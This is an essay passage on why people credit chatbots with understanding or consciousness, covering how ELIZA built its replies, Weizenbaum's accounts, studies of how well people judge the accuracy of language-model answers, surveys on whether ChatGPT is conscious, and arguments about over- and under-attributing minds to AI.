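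Arora and colleagues argue that some representations built from neurons are interpretable. This seems to conflict with the median score of 0 that Bricken and colleagues gave neurons, but their score came from a one-layer model with 512 neurons, and larger networks may have less need to use one neuron for several meanings. However, BERT's neurons each seemed to have one clear meaning until Bolukbasi and colleagues tested them on different text. A claim that neurons are interpretable is therefore convincing only if their meanings stay the same across different kinds of text and readers find far fewer such neurons in a randomized copy of the network.

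## Observations and surveys of people crediting chatbots with understanding

Most of the material in the experiments described so far did not state how its parts were connected. A chatbot's sentences can state connections outright, as in the earlier example of the Parthenon's statue of Athena, but users may still add assumptions of their own, such as that the chatbot believes what it says, wants to help or has understood the question.

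Like a neighbour list, a chatbot's answer doesn't show what produced it. A historian could have written the sentence about the Parthenon, but someone who couldn't read the language could also have copied it from a guidebook. Readers who interpret the sentence with ordinary charity will assume its source is more like the historian.

The comparison between lists and chatbots fails in other respects. People can check whether a chatbot's sentences are true, but a bare list of words makes no claim to check. Users can also ask a follow-up question and see whether the next answer fits. And chatbots produce phrases such as "I think" and "I'm sorry", which they learned from text by people who mostly meant them. These phrases already suggest a mind behind the words, an idea that the reader of a list has to supply.

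Users also write half of the conversation. The first well-known chatbot depended on this, much as Garfinkel's counsellor depended on the students' questions.

### How ELIZA produced its replies

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum built the chatbot ELIZA at MIT. He explained how it worked in *ELIZA* (1966), partly to make it seem less magical. The program searched the user's input for keywords. Each keyword had templates for splitting the sentence and rules for building a reply from the pieces.

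Suppose someone types "It seems that you hate me." One template is

(0 YOU 0 ME)

where 0 stands for any number of words. It splits the sentence into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". A rule that goes with this template is

(WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU)

where 3 stands for the third piece, so ELIZA types "What makes you think I hate you". The program does nothing with "hate" except copy it. If the user had typed "It seems that you zorp me", ELIZA would have asked what made them think it zorped them.

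ELIZA ranked some keywords above others. In "I know everybody laughed at me", "everybody" outranked "I", so ELIZA typed "Who in particular are you thinking of". When it found no keyword, it typed something like "Please go on" or went back to an earlier remark.

ELIZA could seem insightful when it returned to something the user had said earlier. In a conversation that Weizenbaum printed, the user says early on that "my boyfriend made me come here". Later the user says that their father is afraid of everybody and, when ELIZA asks what else comes to mind, types "Bullies." ELIZA asks whether that has "anything to do with the fact that your boyfriend made you come here". Many readers will think ELIZA is suggesting that the boyfriend is a bully too.

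"Bullies" wasn't one of ELIZA's keywords. Whenever "my" was the highest-ranking keyword in a sentence, ELIZA stored a reworded copy of that sentence. When it later found no keywords, it sometimes printed the oldest stored copy, so it could have given the same reply to an unrelated word such as "cabbages". As with a neighbour list, the reader supplied the connection between two things the program had put side by side.

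Weizenbaum pointed out that ELIZA's script did contain some knowledge of the world. He thought that people who say "everybody" usually have someone in particular in mind, and he wrote the rule for that word accordingly. A user who found the resulting question perceptive was partly right, but it reflected Weizenbaum's understanding of people rather than any understanding in the program.

### What Weizenbaum saw and what others measured

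Weizenbaum had ELIZA play a psychotherapist because a therapist can appear to know almost nothing without seeming ignorant. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. The patient also credits the therapist with knowledge and insight, which Weizenbaum called "the speaker's contribution to the conversation", the speaker being the patient.

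Joseph Weizenbaum reported that some people were "very hard to convince" that his chatbot ELIZA wasn't human. He didn't say how many, or how many had tried it.

Weizenbaum's best-known story is about his secretary. In *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967), he wrote that she had watched him work on ELIZA for a long time and one day asked to talk with it. After typing a few sentences, she asked him to leave the room. *Weizenbaum's secretary*, an online history of the story, concludes that she did use the program. A later retelling, IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*, says she "insisted" that he leave, and reports that users still felt close to ELIZA after Weizenbaum explained that it didn't understand them.

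The secretary's request for privacy doesn't show that she thought ELIZA understood her, since people also want privacy when they write in a diary. In a 2019 podcast, Weizenbaum's daughter Miriam objected that her father had treated the story as evidence of foolishness and overlooked the woman's need for a way to express her feelings.

In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum wrote that short exposures to ELIZA could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Ten years earlier he had written that once someone explains such a program in plain language, "its magic crumbles away". The two claims may be true of different people, but he published no counts for either. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter later wrote about the "Eliza effect", people's tendency to read far more understanding into a computer's words than is warranted. His example was a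 cash machine that displays "THANK YOU", which a naive customer might take for gratitude.

Shrager (2024) argues in *ELIZA Reinterpreted* that Weizenbaum intended ELIZA as a tool for studying how people interpret computers, not as a chatbot. In 1966 Weizenbaum proposed making ELIZA gradually worse to find out when people would stop believing in it, and an outline recently found among his papers describes more experiments. According to Shrager, he never carried them out. Shrager also argues that ELIZA's users weren't making an unusual error, because people interpret what they read all the time.

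Weizenbaum had even suggested a measure, in a sarcastic article of 1962 about programs that appear intelligent. Their success, he wrote, was

share of observers fooled × how long they stay fooled

A program that fooled half its users for ten minutes would score the same on this measure as one that fooled a quarter of them for twenty.

In 2024, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people hold five-minute typed conversations and then say whether they had been talking to a person. Participants said yes 22% of the time for ELIZA, 54% for GPT-4 and 67% for real people. ELIZA might have done better in 1966, when hardly anyone had used a chatbot. Mistaking a program for a person is also different from feeling understood by something you know is a program, which is what the secretary's story is supposed to illustrate.

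### How accurate people think the answers are

Researchers can compare people's trust in a language model with how often it is right. They couldn't do this with ELIZA, which gave no factual answers. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested 301 people in the United States. Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct.

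The researchers also measured the model's own confidence, which users don't normally see. For multiple-choice questions, this was the probability the model assigned to its chosen answer. For short-answer questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true".

They then calculated how well each kind of confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, using the same measure as the fuzzing test for feature labels, on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement 1. These are the results for 122 of the participants, who saw the models' ordinary explanations:

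| Model and type of question | Correct answers | Separation by the model's confidence | Separation by people's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 55% | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 50% | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short answer | 63% | 0.78 | 0.59 |

People did only slightly better than guessing at telling which answers were correct. The models had useful information about which answers were probably wrong, but their explanations left it out. People also overestimated how accurate the answers were.

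To measure how far confidence was from accuracy, Steyvers and colleagues sorted answers into groups by confidence and calculated

calibration error = sum of (share of answers in the group) × |average confidence − accuracy|

Suppose someone gives 30 of 40 answers a 90% chance of being right, but only 60% of those are right. They give the other 10 a 50% chance, and half are right. Their error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the share of answers in each group: 0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0, or about 0.23. When people judged GPT-3.5's answers, their error was about 0.29, mostly from overconfidence. It was nearly the same whether or not they thought they knew the subject.

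Part of this overconfidence may come from how the researchers chose the questions. They picked similar numbers of questions from most levels of the model's confidence, so the share of hard questions was probably higher than in normal use. Someone who assumed from experience that chatbots are usually right would have overestimated the accuracy of these answers. The selection doesn't explain as easily why people were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

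Another 179 people saw explanations that varied in length and in how sure they sounded. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the shortest versions, of about nine words, contained only a statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]." Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest ones.

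People were also much less confident in answers that began with "I am not sure". When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's own confidence, people's estimates were closer to the truth. This was a reanalysis of answers already collected, so it doesn't show how people would react to a chatbot that always expressed its doubts accurately.

Knowing when to doubt an answer didn't help participants find a better one. They chose the model's answer on 82% of the multiple-choice questions. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right 39% of the time.

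*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) also found overconfidence. People judged whether claims were true with help from a model or from retrieved text. Even when they were wrong, their average confidence was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. But they were less confident with the model's explanations than with retrieved text, so an explanation doesn't always persuade people more than other kinds of help.

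Current models would get far more of these questions right, so high confidence in them would be more reasonable, but people wouldn't necessarily be better at spotting the remaining errors. These experiments also don't show that participants credited the models with understanding, since people trust calculators without thinking that calculators understand arithmetic.

### Asking people whether ChatGPT has experiences

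In 2024, Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming published a survey in which 300 people in the United States rated ChatGPT on a scale from 1 (clearly not conscious of anything) to 100 (clearly conscious). Sixty-seven percent chose a number above 1.

Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* reported this as showing that most people believe chatbots are conscious, and the headline of the University of Waterloo's *Is AI conscious?* answered "Most people say yes". But a person who chose 2 out of 100 had only declined to rule out consciousness completely.

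In a newer study, *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) gave the same scale to 410 American adults in July and August 2024. A majority (57%) again chose a number above 1, the lowest possible answer, but the median was 6, so about half chose 6 or less. The average was 21.5, which is 20.5 points above the lowest answer. Anyone who chose 51 or more was at least 50 points above it, so at most 20.5/50, or 41%, could have done so. The real share was probably much smaller.

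Results depend on how the question is asked. In a 2023 survey that offered three answers to the question "Do you think ChatGPT is sentient?", 10% of American adults said yes, 37% weren't sure and 53% said no. Presumably, many people who would choose 6 on a scale of 100 would answer "no" or "not sure" to this question.

Even a single number is hard to interpret. Someone who answers 6 could think there is a small chance that ChatGPT is fully conscious, be certain that it is very slightly conscious, or dislike giving extreme answers. Live Science reports that, according to the researchers, people outside the field understand the idea of conscious experience differently from neuroscientists or psychologists.

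Colombatto and colleagues also asked participants to rate, again from 1 to 100, how capable ChatGPT was of 20 mental states. Participants gave much higher ratings to states related to intelligence, such as planning, knowing and reasoning, which averaged 59, than to states related to experience, such as fear, happiness and guilt, which averaged 12.

Either before or after this, the same people answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer they saw "ChatGPT's choice" and could change their own. When the two differed, they switched 58% of the time. The advice actually came from earlier participants, who had been right about as often, so switching left accuracy unchanged at about 63%.

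People who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent took its advice more often, but those who rated it as more conscious took it no more often, and if anything slightly less. Earlier work had given some support to the idea that people trust humanlike machines more, but Colombatto and colleagues considered it unclear whether seeming conscious has the same effect. Their result means that a survey about consciousness can't be used to measure how much people rely on a chatbot.

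According to *The Embodied Hijack* (2026), a review of earlier studies found that users consistently attribute beliefs, intentions and goals to systems that they admit don't have them. Some of this may be only a manner of speaking, as when a driver says the car doesn't want to start. Counting such remarks would therefore overstate what people believe, though a survey that asks for considered opinions would miss them.

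The most recent work looks at which features of a chatbot's text affect people's judgements. *AI models as consciousness attributors* (2026) describes a survey in which signs of self-reflection and emotion made a chatbot seem more conscious than signs of knowledge did. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* (2026) gives the example of "I might be wrong", and says that references to a personal past have a similar effect. It also cites a Google engineer who knew how such systems work but said in 2022 that LaMDA, the company's chatbot, was sentient, partly because it could discuss its emotions.

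In the 2023 survey data, people who used ChatGPT more often gave it higher ratings for consciousness. Use might raise the ratings, or people who already find chatbots mindlike might use them more. In an experiment cited by Colombatto and colleagues, reading as few as three answers from a language model led people to credit it with more mental abilities, which supports the first explanation. All of these opinions concern much weaker chatbots than those of late 2026.

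### Semantic pareidolia and noosemia

Pareidolia is the tendency to see patterns that aren't there, such as faces in clouds. In *AI and Semantic Pareidolia*, Floridi (2025) thinks people do the same with AI systems, seeing consciousness, intelligence and emotions that the systems don't have. He expects this tendency to grow as people spend more time online, become more isolated and use better AI from companies that profit from the illusion.

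Floridi assumes in his definition that there is nothing to see. This is reasonable for clouds, because people know how clouds form and that nobody arranges them into faces. But people use the same ability to see faces in photographs, which do contain them, so knowing that someone sees faces easily doesn't tell us whether a face is there. Similarly, a readiness to see minds could lead people to be wrong about ELIZA and right about their neighbours, and it doesn't settle which of these a language model is more like.

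The definition also groups intelligence with consciousness. Today's models can prove conjectures that mathematicians had left open for decades, so anyone who says they lack intelligence has to define the word in a way that excludes this. Colombatto's participants distinguished between the two, rating ChatGPT 59 for intelligence and 12 for consciousness. If fluent text were enough to make people see minds, both ratings should probably have been high. Semantic pareidolia might explain why people credited ChatGPT with any feelings at all, but not why that rating was so low.

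The idea would be more useful as a prediction about what makes people see minds in chatbots. Researchers could test it by adding "I might be wrong" to the same answers from the same model. If ratings of consciousness went up, the wording would have caused the rise. That would show that people respond to something other than the model itself, but not that a rating of 1 was correct.

In *Noosemia*, De Santis and Rizzi (2025) propose the term "noosemia," from the Greek for "mind" and "sign," for people's tendency to attribute intentions and an inner life to generative AI because of how it uses language. They trace this to users' surprise at good answers and inability to see how a system produces them. They distinguish it from the ELIZA effect because ELIZA followed a narrow script, while current systems can respond to almost anything.

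De Santis and Rizzi specify that noosemia concerns what users attribute to a system, not what the system has. So unlike semantic pareidolia, it doesn't by definition require the attribution to be false, although they often call it a "projection". They offer no way to measure noosemia. They started from personal experiences, such as De Santis's first conversation with ChatGPT in 2022, and describe their study as exploratory.

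If surprise and mystery lead people to see minds in chatbots, the effect should weaken as people get used to chatbots or learn how they work. The higher ratings from frequent users seem to count against this, but using a chatbot every day doesn't teach people how it works. The stories about ELIZA conflict on whether explaining the program weakens the effect. Researchers could test this by explaining how a model works to a randomly chosen half of a group, then comparing the two halves' ratings.

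### Denying a machine credit for what it can do

People can also make the opposite mistake and deny that a machine has an ability it does have. The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf call this anthropocentric bias. One form of it is to conclude from a failed test that a model lacks an ability, when something else about the test caused the failure. Lake and Murphy's questions to BERT may have had this problem, because they required it to choose between sentences that people seldom write.

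The other form is to dismiss a success because the model didn't achieve it the way a person would. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer had learned to add numbers that wrap around, like the hours on a clock. It turned the numbers into angles and combined them using trigonometry. Hardly anyone adds like this, but the network got the right answers even for pairs of numbers it hadn't seen in training, so it would be strange to say that it couldn't add.

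*Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) argues that one system can be described correctly at several levels, so arguments against crediting language models with beliefs because of how they work are often too quick. A common argument of this kind is that the models only predict the next word. A historian's brain consists of cells that send signals to one another, but this doesn't show that the historian knows nothing about Greece.

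ELIZA's rule for using stored sentences fully explains its reply to "Bullies" and could have produced the same reply to "Cabbages", so there is no reason left to credit ELIZA with insight. "It predicts the next word" explains much less because it describes what a model produces but not how. A model might predict the next word of a proof by copying a similar proof or by working out what follows, and only copying would remove the reason to credit it with understanding.

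*Three frameworks for AI mentality* also describes an argument for attributing mental states to chatbots. People can often predict what ChatGPT will say by thinking of it as a helpful assistant with beliefs and goals, and the simplest explanation might be that it has something similar. But readers can also predict what a fictional character like Sherlock Holmes would say, so a model could be producing a character's words without having the character's beliefs.

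*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines two general arguments against attributing any mental states to language models. The first is that the models' apparently intelligent behaviour breaks down in unfamiliar cases. The second is that this behaviour is better explained without a mind. Grzankowski and colleagues find both arguments strong against the view that models have minds like ours, but not strong enough to rule out every mental state. They would accept talk of a model's knowledge or beliefs if the words imply nothing very demanding, and they advise more caution about consciousness.

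### Competence, understanding and consciousness

Someone who says that a chatbot "understands" may mean only that it gets things right (task competence). Understanding in a fuller sense usually includes the ability to explain an answer, draw conclusions from it and apply it to new cases. Weizenbaum meant something like this when he wrote that the crucial test was drawing valid conclusions from what one hears, and that keeping a conversation going was not enough. Consciousness, as used in the surveys, means having experiences.

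None of these guarantees the others. A pocket calculator is competent at arithmetic, but few people think it understands numbers or feels anything. A newborn baby can presumably feel pain but can't do sums.

Competence is the easiest to check, because researchers can score answers. A reader's impression is a poor substitute for this check, as the scores of about 0.6 in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues show. A user who knows the subject well might do better, but most of those participants didn't know it well, and people often ask chatbots about things they don't know.

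A good answer is limited evidence of understanding, because models have correctly defined concepts and then misapplied them. Follow-up questions can provide more evidence, especially if they cover cases unlike anything in the training text, as can experiments that change a model's internal states to see what its answers depend on. These tests could show what a model can do with a concept and how, but they couldn't settle whether that counts as understanding for someone who thinks, as Harnad did, that symbols also need a connection to the senses.

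Researchers don't agree on what a test for consciousness should look for. In *AI and Consciousness* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that we don't know whether AI systems will soon be conscious, and won't know before companies have built thousands or millions of systems whose consciousness is in dispute. A chatbot's own statements don't help much, because a model trained on human writing would probably write about feelings whether or not it had any.

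*AI models as consciousness attributors* separates whether a system is conscious from whether people think it is, and surveys can answer only the second question. It also reports that the same feature of a chatbot's text can make the chatbot seem more conscious to some people and less so to others, so at least some of them must be misjudging what that feature shows.
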